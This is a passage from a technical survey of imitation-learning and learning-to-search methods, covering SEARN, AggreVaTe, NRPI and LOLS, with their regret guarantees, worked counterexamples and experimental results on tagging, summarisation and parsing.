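The mixture update and the idea of counting calls both come from conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed for reinforcement learning in 2002. In that setting there is no expert, and the learner estimates the costs-to-go of its own current policy π. Ordinary policy iteration then switches completely to a new policy π′ that takes the action with the lowest estimate in every state. If the estimates are wrong in some states, π′ can turn out worse than π, because the switch also changes which states the learner visits. Kakade and Langford instead used

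π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

where α plays the role of SEARN's β.

Their analysis covers tasks with no fixed end, in which a cost counts for less by a factor γ with each step of delay, and it scales the total so that it lies between 0 and R. Let G be the average amount by which the actions of π′ lower the cost-to-go, in the states that π visits. Let ε here be the largest average advantage of π′, positive or negative, in any single state. The total cost then falls by at least

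α/(1 − γ) × (G − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))).

For small α the gain G outweighs the penalty, so π′ only needs to be better on average, not in every state. Setting α to (1 − γ)G/(4R) guarantees a reduction of at least G²/(8R). These steps are also small. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and G = 0.1, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed reduction is 0.00125. The algorithm estimates G from fresh runs before each update and stops when the estimate is too low.

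Conservative policy iteration, which uses the same kind of update as SEARN, can start from a bad policy and accepts a change only when it should lower the cost. SEARN starts from a policy that is optimal on the training data but unusable without the correct outputs, so it has to accept changes that raise the cost. Its theorem limits the total increase.

SEARN does gain something from this starting point. Conservative policy iteration gets closer to the optimum when its runs start in states that an optimal policy would visit, and Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge to choose the starting states. In SEARN's early rounds, the expert leads the learner through such states. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still lacked a version guaranteed to improve at every step when a learned function approximates the values.

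### Experiments on labelling sequences

Daumé and colleagues tested SEARN on four tasks in which the output is a sequence of labels:

- **Handwriting recognition:** reading words from images of their letters. The data contain 6,600 words written by 150 people.
- **Spanish named entities:** finding the names of people, places and organisations in text.
- **Chunking:** dividing English sentences into short phrases and labelling each one, for instance as a noun phrase.
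- **Joint chunking and tagging:** choosing a part of speech and a phrase label for every word.

The experiments compared SEARN with plain classifiers and with structured methods such as conditional random fields and max-margin Markov networks, which score each complete output and search for the highest-scoring one. The table shows the best result in each group. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Plain classifier | Other structured method | SEARN |
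|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, about 600 training words | 82.63 | 87.00 (max-margin Markov network) | 87.55 |
| Handwriting, about 6,000 training words | 82.52 | 74.12 (structured perceptron) | 90.91 |
| Spanish names, 300 training sentences | 93.74 | 94.94 (conditional random field) | 95.91 |
| Spanish names, 8,324 training sentences | 97.31 | 95.32 (structured perceptron) | 98.17 |
| Chunking | 86.09 | 94.77 (conditional random field) | 94.47 |
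| Joint chunking and tagging | 93.94 | 96.48 (conditional random field) | 96.98 |

The handwriting and joint-task scores are percentages of correct labels. The chunking score is an F-score, which penalises both missed phrases and wrongly proposed ones. The paper calls the scores for Spanish names F-scores in one place and accuracies in another.

SEARN improved every type of classifier in every task where the researchers tested it with and without SEARN. On the larger handwriting set, for example, it raised a linear support vector machine's score from 82.42 to 90.58. Only on chunking did another method score higher, a conditional random field that used different features. On the small datasets, SEARN beat the best structured methods by small margins. On the larger sets of words and names, the strongest structured methods were too slow to run, so SEARN could be compared only with the structured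 perceptron, which is weak.

These results are little evidence of the value of cost-to-go estimates, because all the SEARN systems used the shortcut in which the expert finishes the output. For handwriting and the joint task, this makes the cost 0 for the correct label and 1 for any other, so the costs contain no more information than an ordinary label. Better costs therefore can't explain the gains on those tasks. The researchers also advise caution because sequence labelling is easy and plain classifiers already do well on it.

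### Summarising documents

Summarisation is a harder test because the quality of a summary is not a sum of scores for its words. The data were 50 collections of 25 news documents, each collection with a query and five human-written summaries. Daumé and colleagues built summaries with a "vine-growth" method, which starts from a sentence's main word and adds only words that depend grammatically on a word already included. The method can therefore shorten "the man ate a big sandwich with pickles" to "the man ate a sandwich". They scored the results with Rouge 2, which measures the overlap in two-word sequences with the human summaries.

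Finding the best way to complete a partial summary is intractable here, so the expert was an approximate search that kept the 20 most promising candidates at each step. The search result also supplied the costs. For 250-word summaries, SEARN with vine growth scored 0.0824. An earlier system, BayeSum, scored 0.0762 with the same training data, and the best entry in the 2005 competition scored 0.0725 without that data. Daumé and colleagues estimate that the extra data would have raised that entry's score to about 0.0789. When SEARN could only select whole sentences, it scored 0.0767, close to BayeSum's score. Much of the improvement therefore came from vine growth, although Daumé and colleagues considered that problem far too complex for the other structured methods.

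### Parsing sentences into graphs of meaning

In *Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation using Learning to Search* (2015), Rao, Vyas and colleagues applied SEARN to a task with many more decisions per sentence, which was to turn sentences into graphs whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the relations between them. The parser picks a concept for each word or name, then a root, and then a relation, or none, for every ordered pair of concepts. A sentence with n words or names can require about n² decisions, so they trained only on sentences with at most ten words or names. In the largest dataset, that left 1,723 of 6,603 training sentences.

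The parser beat the existing system, JAMR, on all five datasets. Its F-score was 0.61 to JAMR's 0.59 on the largest dataset, and 0.44 to JAMR's 0.23 on a set of online discussions. But a version that gave each word its most frequent concept, and used SEARN only for the relations, came within 0.02 of the full parser on every dataset.

### Costs and weaknesses

The final policy is a random mixture of all the classifiers from training. Each decision uses only one of them, chosen at random, so running the policy is not slow, but all of them have to be stored. Storing two dozen classifiers is easy if they are small and linear but would be a burden if they were large neural networks. Because of the random choice, the same sentence can receive different tags on different runs.

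Training takes a lot of computation unless the expert's shortcut is available. With 45 possible tags, a ten-word sentence needs at least 450 roll-outs per round, one for each tag at each word. That adds up to 10,800 roll-outs over 24 rounds and about two million over the theorem's 4,600 rounds.

Another problem is that each round runs the earlier classifiers on the same sentences that trained them, where they make fewer mistakes than on new text, so the states and costs are too optimistic. Daumé and colleagues did not find this to be serious in their experiments. They suggest training ten classifiers per round, each on nine tenths of the data, and using on each sentence the one that was not trained on it. Training then takes about ten times as much computation.

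SEARN also depends on a good starting policy, which is a fairly mild requirement for structured prediction. Daumé and colleagues show that whenever the search needed to train a max-margin Markov network is feasible, finding the expert's best action takes at most a constant factor longer. However, an expert that reads the training labels is optimal only for those labels, which may contain noise. A cautious output might do better on average but differ from the expert's in several decisions. Since SEARN changes one decision at a time when it measures costs, it may never find that output.

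If the expert is bad, the theorem helps little, because it only limits how much worse than the expert the final policy can be. LOLS was designed for that case.

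## AggreVaTe: the expert's cost-to-go on the learner's own states

When an expert can complete a partial output with little computation, SEARN users usually have the expert complete it instead of running the current mixture. Ross and Bagnell built AggreVaTe around this shortcut and proved a guarantee for it. AggreVaTe does not require SEARN's random mixtures, so the final policy can be a single classifier or network.

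### The algorithm

Training starts with an empty dataset and any policy π_1 from the policy class Π. Round i then goes as follows:

1. Start a new run and pick a step t at random from 1 to T.
2. Let the current policy π_i control the run up to step t − 1. Optionally, let the expert make each of these decisions with a small probability β_i.
3. At step t, try some action a in the current state s.
4. Let the expert control the rest of the run, and record the total cost from step t onwards.
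5. Store s, t, a and this cost, and repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are m new examples.
6. Train the next policy, π_{i+1}, on the examples from all rounds so far.

After N rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation runs. In the default version, the expert controls the whole roll-in during the first round and none of it afterwards. The examples include t because the cost-to-go depends on how many steps are left. For instance, driving off the cliff has a cost-to-go of 50 with 50 steps left, but only 5 with 5 left.

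Because each training example takes a whole run, Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine it.

### Training on costs

If a simulator can restore the state s, steps 3 and 4 can cover every action, and training becomes cost-sensitive classification with a cost for each action. Searching directly for the policy with the lowest total cost is often intractable, because a small change in a classifier's parameters can switch its action and make the cost jump. Ross and Bagnell therefore recommend smoother substitutes, such as support vector machines with weighted examples, or ranking methods.

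On a real road, the learner sees the cost of only one action per example, a setting known as partial information. Regression on the costs works unchanged here, because it needs only one measured cost for each example.

Importance weighting can also fill in the missing costs. If the learner tries one of K actions at random, it multiplies the measured cost by K and enters 0 for the other actions. At the bend in the cliff road, with three actions, going straight on gets an entry of 150 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. These entries average to the correct cost of 50, but individually they are very noisy.

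Trying actions uniformly at random is simple but wastes many runs on obviously bad actions. Algorithms for contextual bandits, problems where a learner sees only the outcome of the option it picks, could choose more carefully. But most of them are also designed to keep costs low during learning, while AggreVaTe needs only a good final policy. Ross and Bagnell left the best way to explore as an open question.

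### The main theorem

Suppose first that the expert takes no part in the roll-in and that each round has unlimited data. Let ℓ_i(π) be the average of Q^e(s, π(s)) over the states that π_i visits, with every step of the run counting equally. The theorem uses ε_regret, the learner's average regret on these losses compared with the best single policy in hindsight, and the quantity

ε_class = min_π (1/N) Σ E_i[Q^e(s, π(s)) − min_a Q^e(s,a)]

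Here E_i is the average over the states from round i. This quantity is the average excess cost of the best single policy in Π compared with a policy that takes the lowest-cost action in every state.

By the performance difference lemma, the extra cost of π_i is T times its average advantage on its own states:

J(π_i) − J(e) = T(ℓ_i(π_i) − v_i),

where v_i is the average of V^e over those states. Averaging over the rounds and using the definition of regret gives

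(1/N) Σ J(π_i) − J(e) = T(min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) − (1/N) Σ v_i + ε_regret).

The expert's choice can't have a lower cost-to-go than the best action, so V^e(s) is at least min_a Q^e(s,a). The first two terms in the bracket therefore sum to at most ε_class, and the average policy's cost is at most J(e) + T(ε_class + ε_regret).

If the expert makes some of the roll-in decisions, the training states differ slightly from the learner's own. Ross and Bagnell assume that β_i is at most (1 − α)^(i−1), so the expert's share shrinks by at least a fraction α each round. The expert then acts somewhere in a run with probability at most Tβ_i, and the mismatch adds at most 2TQ_max·min(1, Tβ_i) to the bound for round i, where Q_max is the highest possible cost-to-go. With T = 100 and α = 0.1, Tβ_i can exceed 1 for the first 44 rounds, and the proof treats the data from these rounds as worthless. After that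 the terms shrink geometrically. The sum of min(1, Tβ_i) over all rounds is at most (log T + 2)/α, or about 66 here, which leads to the full theorem:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π̄) ≤ J(e) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T/(αN)).

The policy π̂ is the best of the N policies, and π̄ picks one of them at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

The last term vanishes as N grows, and so does ε_regret if the learner is no-regret. The remaining term, Tε_class, depends on the policy class and on the states that training visits. If the best policy in Π loses an average of 0.01 per step on these states, this term adds at most 1 to the cost of a 100-step run. ε_class already includes the size of each mistake, so the bound has no separate factor u for how much one wrong action can raise the cost.

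Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, define ε_class by comparing the learner's action with the expert's instead of with the action that has the lowest cost-to-go. The proof still holds. On the same data, the resulting bound is never worse than DAgger's uTε, because a disagreement with the expert adds at most u. Their ε_class can also be negative, which means the learner beats the expert.

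### When the regret does not vanish

The theorem holds for any sequence of policies, but it is useful only if ε_regret becomes small. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all the data shrinks it at a rate of about (log N)/N. Classification costs are not convex, and *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that a learner that picks a policy from Π itself in each round, even at random, can have regret that never shrinks. This is true even when the learner observes the expert's exact advantages.

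This can happen, for example, in a run of ten steps where the first action has no cost and leads into either a left-hand or a right-hand area. At every later step, the correct action is to go right in the left-hand area and left in the right-hand area, and each mistake costs 1. If Π contains only "always left" and "always right", either policy makes nine mistakes per run. But exactly one of the two policies is correct in each later state, so in hindsight one of them would have averaged at most 4.5 mistakes per run on the states collected. The regret is therefore at least 4.5 per run, however long training continues.

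A policy that tosses a coin at every step does better and makes 4.5 mistakes on average. Li and Zhang showed that such mixtures solve the problem in general. If the learner draws a new policy from Π at every step, as SEARN does, the loss is linear in the mixture weights, and standard algorithms achieve an average regret of order 1/√N. Drawing one policy for the whole run would still lead to nine mistakes here.

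### The price of using regression

With regression, the theorem can be stated in terms of prediction errors. Suppose the learner tries actions uniformly at random and collects m examples per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra cost is

2√|A|·T·√(ε̂_class + ε̂_regret + O(√(log(1/δ)/(Nm)))),

plus the same last term as before. |A| is the number of actions, and ε̂_class is how much higher the squared error of the best available regressor is than that of the best possible one. Random variation in the roll-outs does not count, because no regressor can predict it.

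The factor 2 appears because the policy can overestimate the cost of the best action and underestimate the cost of the one it picks. The factor √|A| comes from bounding the largest error over the actions by the sum of their squared errors. Taking the square root converts squared errors back into costs.

Because of these factors, the guarantee requires very accurate predictions. With four actions and T = 100, the bound guarantees an extra cost of at most 1 only if the total under the outer root is at most about 0.000006. That is a typical prediction error of 0.0025 on costs that can be as high as 100. The sampling error in the bound shrinks like (Nm)^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many runs.

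Regression can also fail this test even when the policy is perfect. If the regressor predicts a cost of 40 for driving off the cliff instead of 50, the car still steers round the bend, but the squared error in that state is 100. Ross and Bagnell note that some other ways of converting the classification problem avoid the square root.

### SEARN as a special case

Frank–Wolfe minimises a function over a convex set. At each step, it finds the corner of the set where a linear approximation of the function is lowest, then moves part of the way towards that corner. In SEARN, the set is all mixtures of classifiers, and its corners are the individual classifiers. Training a new classifier h′ finds a corner, and the update βh′ + (1 − β)h moves the mixture towards it. Ross and Bagnell therefore describe SEARN with expert roll-outs as AggreVaTe with a Frank–Wolfe update.

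They refer to the online version of Frank–Wolfe by Hazan and Kale (2012), in *Projection-free Online Learning*. Many online methods take a step that may leave the permitted set and then project the result back onto it, which can take a lot of computation in large problems. Hazan and Kale's method instead needs only one linear minimisation per round. It does not match SEARN exactly, because it uses the losses from all rounds so far, while SEARN discards its old examples.

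Avoiding projections also slows learning. According to *Optimized projection-free algorithms for online learning* (2025), online Frank–Wolfe has total regret of order N^(3/4) for convex losses, which is worse than standard methods with projections. Cutting the average regret to a tenth can take 10,000 times as many rounds, versus 100 times for a method whose total regret grows like √N.

This connection gives SEARN's shortcut the theoretical justification it had lacked. The guarantee now depends on how well the expert, rather than the current mixture, recovers from a mistake. Ross and Bagnell think the theory also explains SEARN's good results. However, they ran no experiments, and in SEARN's handwriting and joint tagging experiments the expert's costs were no more informative than ordinary labels.

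### Two roads

AggreVaTe's main weakness is that the expert's cost-to-go assumes the expert takes over from the next step on. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a choice between a short, narrow road beside cliffs and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert's total cost is 10 on the narrow road and 15 on the safe road. Every policy in Π drives the safe road as well as the expert does but falls off the narrow road 30 per cent of the time, which brings the total cost to 100. A learner that takes the narrow road therefore has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37.

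At the fork, the expert's cost-to-go is 10 for the narrow road and 15 for the wide one, so the narrow road has the lower cost in the training data. The table shows the expected loss per run for each choice, depending on which road the learner took while collecting data. The loss is the sum of the expert's advantages.

| Road taken during data collection | Loss of a policy that picks the narrow road | Loss of a policy that picks the wide road |
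|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 at the fork + 27 on the road = 27 | 5 at the fork + 27 on the road = 32 |
| Wide | 0 | 5 |

The 27 is the 30 per cent chance of falling multiplied by 90, the difference between falling and driving like the expert. Both policies have this loss on the narrow-road data, because no policy in Π can drive safely in those states. The choice at the fork makes a difference of 5, always in favour of the narrow road.

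A learner that kept taking the wide road would have a regret of 5 per run, so a no-regret learner must eventually stop taking it. From then on, nearly all the new data come from the narrow road, and Tε_class approaches 27. The theorem's bound is then 10 + 27 = 37, which equals the learner's actual cost. The bound holds, but the learner could have achieved a cost of 15. Choosing the best policy on validation runs helps only if some round produced a policy that takes the wide road.

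*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in general, no algorithm can use the same oracle to find the wide road when Π does not contain the expert. The result also appears in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023). The proof uses a task that resembles a combination lock. Each policy in Π is a fixed sequence of left and right turns, and one sequence leads to success. Almost all the others end in a random one of about 2^T final states, where success depends on an arbitrary rule that the expert knows.

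The expert can succeed from almost anywhere, so its cost-to-go is 0 for both actions at every turn except the last, and the oracle doesn't reveal the right sequence. Although one policy in Π does as well as the expert, any algorithm that comes within 1/4 of the best success rate needs on the order of C queries to a simulator or to the oracle, where C is the number of policies in Π. C can be as large as 2^T, which is about a billion for T = 30.

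If Π does contain the expert, the thesis shows that AggreVaTe needs on the order of T² log(|Π|/δ)/ε² runs to come within ε of the expert, when the total cost of a run is at most 1. This guarantee is weaker than the one for cloning with the log loss, which needs only about log(|Π|/δ)/ε recorded runs when the expert is deterministic, however long the task. AggreVaTe's guarantees are therefore most useful between these extremes, when Π cannot copy the expert exactly but contains a policy whose mistakes the expert can correct at little added cost.

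### NRPI: expert states, learner roll-outs

Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm, No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI), swaps the roles of expert and learner. It starts in a state that a good policy (the expert's, for example) would visit, tries an action and lets the current learner finish the run. The training costs are Q^{π_i}, the learner's own cost-to-go, and as in AggreVaTe the algorithm trains on the data from all rounds. NRPI needs no expert if suitable starting states are available from another source, so it is also a method for reinforcement learning.

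Let ν be the distribution of starting states. For any policy π′ in Π, let D(ν, π′) be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that ν and π′ give to each state, averaged over the steps. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no states in common. The guarantee is

J(π̄) ≤ J(π′) + Tε_regret + TQ_max D(ν, π′).

The proof applies the performance difference lemma with π′ generating the states. NRPI samples states from ν instead, and this change of distribution adds the last term. The remainder is the learner's regret.

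This bound compares the learner with the best policy it can represent, so a very strong expert no longer distorts the costs. But the starting states have to be very accurate. With T = 100 and Q_max = 100, the last term is 10,000 × D, which exceeds the highest possible cost of a run when D is above 0.01.

In the two-road example, the roll-outs would show that the learner's cost on the narrow road is 37. But if the starting states come from the expert, none are on the wide road. The policy that takes the wide road then has a D close to 2, and the theorem gives no guarantee. NRPI may still find this policy if the learner can already drive the wide road, but it collects no training examples there. Ross and Bagnell point out that the algorithm would find the best policy in Π if the starting states gradually approached that policy's own, but they knew of no method that ensures this.

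### Does the last policy work?

Both theorems bound the average cost of the N policies, so at least one policy must meet the bound, but it may not be the last. Drawing a policy at random for each run gives the same guarantee, as Ross and colleagues had noted for DAgger. Finding the best policy is harder because it requires either a lot of data in every round or storing every policy for a final test. Many practitioners keep the last policy, which has trained on the most data. Ross and Bagnell say their guarantee also covers the last policy if the distribution of visited states converges during training.

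Cheng and Boots showed that it may not. In their example, a run has two steps, and the policy is a single number x, used as the action at both. The first action has no cost and moves the system to the state θx, where θ is a constant. The second action costs (θx − x)², so x = 0 is optimal. The expert always chooses an action equal to the current state, so its cost-to-go after any first action is 0. AggreVaTe therefore learns only from the second step, where it sets the next x to the average of the states reached so far.

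With θ = 10 and a first policy of x = 1, the next policies are 10, 55 and 220, and the cost rises from 81 to 8,100, then to about 245,000 and 3.9 million. Each update fits the old states better but moves the new state ten times as far as it moves the policy. With θ = 0.5, the same procedure gives policies of 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and x slowly approaches 0.

In general, θ is the ratio between how strongly the training loss responds to a change in the roll-in policy and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Cheng and Boots proved that if the loss is strongly convex and θ is below 1, the policies converge. The last policy's average advantage is then at most

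ε̃ + constant × N^(−2(1−θ)),

where ε̃ is small if, for the states of any single policy, Π contains a policy that does well there. The rate is the best possible. For θ = 0.5 the second term falls like 1/N, but for θ = 0.9 it takes 100,000 times as many rounds to reduce it to a tenth. With a fixed number of random samples per round, a constant error also remains, similar in size to the error from trying to pick the best policy.

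If θ is above 1, they suggest two remedies. The first lets the expert make a fixed share of the roll-in decisions, but for θ = 2 and T = 100 their condition requires a share of more than 99.3 per cent, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The second, more practical remedy adds a penalty for departing from the expert's actions on the expert's own states, which amounts to keeping some ordinary demonstrations in the training data. For θ = 2, this roughly doubles the error bound. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, adjusted the strength of such a stabilising term during training. In simulations of pole balancing and walking, this made the policy fluctuate less from round to round.

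However, convergence does not guarantee a good policy. Lee, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) proved in *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning* that when θ is below 1, exactly one policy is optimal on the states it visits, and that gradient descent with exact gradients converges to it. In the two-roads example, the policy that takes the narrow road is optimal in this sense, although the learner's cost would be less than half as high on the wide road.

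## LOLS: improving on a poor reference policy

SEARN and AggreVaTe are guaranteed to produce a learner that does nearly as well as the expert, which Chang and colleagues call the reference policy. This is of little use when the reference is poor. Their example is the front page of a busy website, where a program chooses which items to show and their position, size, font and colour. The site already has a set of rules for this and can measure how users respond, but nobody knows the correct layout, so there are no annotated answers for building a better reference. A learner that is almost as good as the rules is pointless, because the site could keep using the rules.

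The reference can also be poor when correct answers are available. In parsing, for example, it may be hard to find the best way to continue from a partial tree that already contains mistakes.

LOLS compares the learner's policy with the reference and with variants of that policy that differ in one decision. The policy is locally optimal if none of these variants has a lower cost. The learner can test this with its own roll-outs, however bad the reference is.

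### The algorithm

LOLS performs roll-in, deviation and roll-out on one training sentence at a time. It first builds a reference e from the correct output. For each of the T steps, it runs the current learner π_i up to that step and tries every action there. After each action, the reference finishes the output with probability β, and otherwise π_i does. LOLS then uses the T resulting lists of costs to update the classifier, which gives π_{i+1}.

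Like AggreVaTe's theorem, the LOLS guarantee applies to the average policy π̄, but Chang and colleagues found that keeping the latest policy was enough in practice.

Unlike SEARN, which makes a new random choice at every decision, LOLS chooses once per roll-out. In the "John saw Mary" example, the wrong tag for "John" costs 1 if the reference finishes and 3 if the alternating learner does, so with β = 0.5 its average cost in LOLS is 2. In SEARN, a mixture with equal shares would average 1.75. The LOLS cost is exactly a weighted average of two costs-to-go,

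Q^out(s,a) = βQ^e(s,a) + (1 − β)Q^{π_i}(s,a),

and the proof of its guarantee relies on this. β also stays fixed during training, and the reference takes no part in the roll-in or in the final policy.

### Who should roll in and who should roll out

Chang and colleagues compared the possible choices:

| | Reference rolls out | Mixture rolls out | Learner rolls out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference rolls in** | Can end up far worse than the reference | Same problem | Same problem |
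| **Learner rolls in** | Can miss large one-step improvements | LOLS | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

If the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out, training ignores the reference, and the task becomes a reinforcement learning problem, which is much harder in general. Two small trees illustrate the problems with the other choices. In both trees, a run has two decisions. The first action, a or b, leads to state A or state B, and the cost comes at the end.

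In the tree for reference roll-in, the final costs are:

| | Second action | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| State A | c | 0 |
| State A | d | 10 |
| State B | f | 0 |
| State B | g | 100 |

The reference takes a and then c, and it would take f in state B. When the reference rolls in, the learner gets training examples from the start and from state A, but none from state B. If the reference also rolls out, a and b both have a cost of 0 at the start, because the reference would follow b with f. So the learner can choose b with no regret on its training data. In state B it has to guess, and if it picks g half the time, its expected cost is 50.

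Rolling out with the learner does not solve this. Suppose a and b look identical to the learner, so it can only choose between them at random. It reaches state B in half of its runs but still has no training examples from there. If it always picks g in that state, its expected cost is again 50. When the learner rolls in, it reaches state B during training, tries both actions and finds that f is better.

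In the tree for reference roll-out, ε is a small positive number, and states A and B look the same to the learner, so it has to choose the same second action in both:

| | Then c | Then d |
|---|---|---|
| First action a | 1 | 1 − ε |
| First action b | 1 + ε | 0 |

The reference takes a and then c, for a cost of 1. Rolling out with the reference gives costs at the start of 1 for a and 1 + ε for b, so the learner picks a. In state A, no decisions remain after the second action, so the learner trains on the true costs and picks d. Its total cost is 1 − ε, slightly better than the reference, as AggreVaTe's guarantee allows, and it has no regret on its training data. But changing its first action to b would reduce the cost to 0. Multiplying all the costs by a large number makes this missed improvement as large as we like.

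With mixed roll-outs, once the learner has settled on d, the cost is β + (1 − β)(1 − ε) for a and β(1 + ε) for b. The cost of b is lower whenever β is less than 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the costs are 0.95 and 0.55, so the learner switches to b and reaches a final cost of 0.

Mixed roll-outs also help in the two-roads example. The narrow road costs the expert 10 but the learner 37 on average, and the wide road costs either of them 15. With β = 0.5, the training cost at the fork is 23.5 for the narrow road and 15 for the wide one, so LOLS, unlike AggreVaTe, learns to take the wide road.

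### The guarantee

Chang and colleagues assume that all the cost comes at the end of a run. J(π) then equals the average of Q^π(s_t, π(s_t)) at any step t. For a learned policy π_i, define

D_i = Σ_t (J(π_i) − min_{π∈Π} E[Q^{π_i}(s_t, π(s_t))]),

where the states come from runs of π_i. Each term is the amount π_i would save by using the best policy in Π at step t and its own decisions at all the other steps. D_i is never negative, because π_i is itself in Π. If D is the average of D_i over the N rounds, the main theorem is

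β(J(π̄) − J(e)) + (1 − β)D ≤ Tδ.

Here δ is the average over rounds and steps of

E[Q^out(s, π_i(s)) − β min_a Q^e(s,a) − (1 − β) min_a Q^{π_i}(s,a)].

The proof bounds the two terms on the left separately. As in the proof for AggreVaTe, J(π_i) − J(e) is at most the sum over the steps of E[Q^e(s, π_i(s)) − min_a Q^e(s,a)]. D_i is at most the sum over the steps of E[Q^{π_i}(s, π_i(s)) − min_a Q^{π_i}(s,a)], because no policy can do better than the lowest-cost action in every state. Weighting the two sums by β and 1 − β and adding them gives Tδ, since the terms Q^e(s, π_i(s)) and Q^{π_i}(s, π_i(s)) combine into Q^out(s, π_i(s)).

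The theorem holds for any reference policy, but what it guarantees depends on how good the reference is. Suppose β = 0.5 and Tδ = 1. Then J(π̄) − J(e) and D add up to at most 2.

If the reference is optimal, neither quantity can be negative, so the learner's cost is at most 2 above the optimum and the possible one-step savings add up to at most 2. If the reference is mediocre, a learner that only matches it must still be nearly locally optimal, with D at most 2, but a learner that beats it by 5 may have a D of up to 7.

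If the reference is very bad, the learner might beat it by 40, and D could then be as high as 42. The theorem therefore does not guarantee local optimality. It only rules out a learner that is no better than the reference and could still improve a lot by changing single decisions.

### A gap that more data cannot close

With a no-regret learner, δ approaches δ_class as the number of rounds grows. When β = 1, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe, and δ_class comes only from the limits of the policy class. For β strictly between 0 and 1, δ_class can stay positive even if Π contains every possible policy, because the learner minimises the average of two costs-to-go, while the theorem's benchmark is the average of their separate minima, which can be lower.

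At the fork in the two-roads example, with β = 0.5, the lowest average cost is 15, for the wide road. The separate minima are 10, for the expert on the narrow road, and 15, for the learner on the wide road, and they average 12.5. The learner is locally optimal, so D = 0, but its cost is 5 higher than the expert's. Weighted by 0.5, that difference accounts for the gap of 2.5 between 15 and 12.5. Adding a perfect driver to Π might not change this, because a learner that always takes the wide road collects no training examples on the narrow one and so never learns to drive there.

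Chang and colleagues would have preferred to bound J(π̄) − J(e) and D separately, but that would require the guarantee to hold for every β at once. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) presents D²LOLS, a variant for language models that avoids the mixture by switching from expert roll-outs to the learner's own partway through training.

### Reaching a local optimum can take exponentially long

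Guaranteeing local optimality from an arbitrary starting policy is hard even for an algorithm with perfect information. Chang and colleagues consider tasks with two actions, 0 and 1, and policies whose action depends only on the step number. A policy is then a string of T bits, and a one-step deviation flips one bit. The algorithm receives the exact cost of every one-step deviation and moves to the lowest-cost one, repeating until no deviation lowers the cost.

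For T = 3, it may go through the policies

000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110.

The algorithm moves from 000 to 001 only if the cost of 001 is no higher than that of 010 or 100. Since the cost falls with every move, it can never visit those two later. In general, once the algorithm has moved from a policy to one of its neighbours, it can't later visit any of the others. Finding the longest such path is the snake-in-the-box problem in combinatorics. The longest path has 4 moves for T = 3, 50 for T = 7 and 98 for T = 8, and its length grows in proportion to 2^T. If costs fall steadily along the path and every other policy has the highest possible cost, the algorithm has to follow the path to its end.

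In this construction, LOLS can't take a shortcut by flipping several bits together, even though it updates on T examples at once, because every flip except the next one on the path has a very high cost.

The result describes a worst case with an artificial cost function and does not cover tasks such as tagging. If the cost is the number of wrong bits, correcting any wrong bit lowers the cost by 1, so the algorithm needs at most T moves. Chang and colleagues left open which other kinds of task make local optimality easy to reach.

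### Experiments

The experiments used β = 0.5 and compared SEARN with all six combinations of roll-in and roll-out. Only parsing gave a clear test of poor references. The parser reads a sentence from left to right and chooses among three actions to build a tree of grammatical links. The optimal reference always leads to the best tree still reachable. The suboptimal reference, which had been the default in earlier work, chooses a good action when one is obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise. The bad reference chooses an arbitrary legal action. Scores are the percentage of words in newspaper text linked to the correct parent.

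| Roll-in | Roll-out | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Reference | Mixture | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Reference | Learner | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Learner | Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner | Mixture (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| SEARN | SEARN | 84.0 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

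LOLS lost only 1.1 points when the reference went from optimal to bad, while learner roll-in with reference roll-out lost 14.9. The paper gives no error bars, but the learner–learner row gives a rough idea of the noise. Those runs don't use the reference, so the differences of up to 0.7 points between their scores are presumably due to chance. By that measure, LOLS and reference roll-outs were equally good with an optimal reference, and LOLS was clearly better with the other two references. LOLS also beat the learner–learner combination by 1.9 points with the bad reference, so even arbitrary roll-outs seem to have helped a little.

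SEARN's score with the bad reference is close to the scores for rolling in with that reference, as expected, since SEARN's roll-in starts as the reference and only gradually shifts to the learner. Chang and colleagues did not know whether a guarantee like theirs could hold for SEARN.

In part-of-speech tagging, with 38,000 training sentences, rolling in with the learner and rolling out with the reference worked best. It got 95.61 per cent of the tags right, compared with 94.88 for SEARN and 94.13 for LOLS. The paper says that LOLS significantly outperforms SEARN on all tasks, but SEARN scored higher on this one. As in SEARN's own tagging experiment, the reference's costs contain no more information than ordinary labels, and roll-outs by an imperfect learner add noise to them. The paper also says that rolling in with the reference is always bad, but in tagging, when combined with reference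 roll-outs, it scored 95.58, almost the same as learner roll-in.

The other test classified records of computer network traffic into five classes, where each wrong class has its own cost. The program makes a series of yes-or-no decisions that narrow down the possible classes. LOLS had an average cost of 0.266 with both an optimal and a bad reference, while SEARN had 0.281 and 0.282. But combining learner roll-in with roll-outs from the bad reference alone also gave 0.266, so this task shows the value of learner roll-in but not of mixed roll-outs, and the experimental evidence for mixing comes from parsing.

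### Learning from the loss of one output

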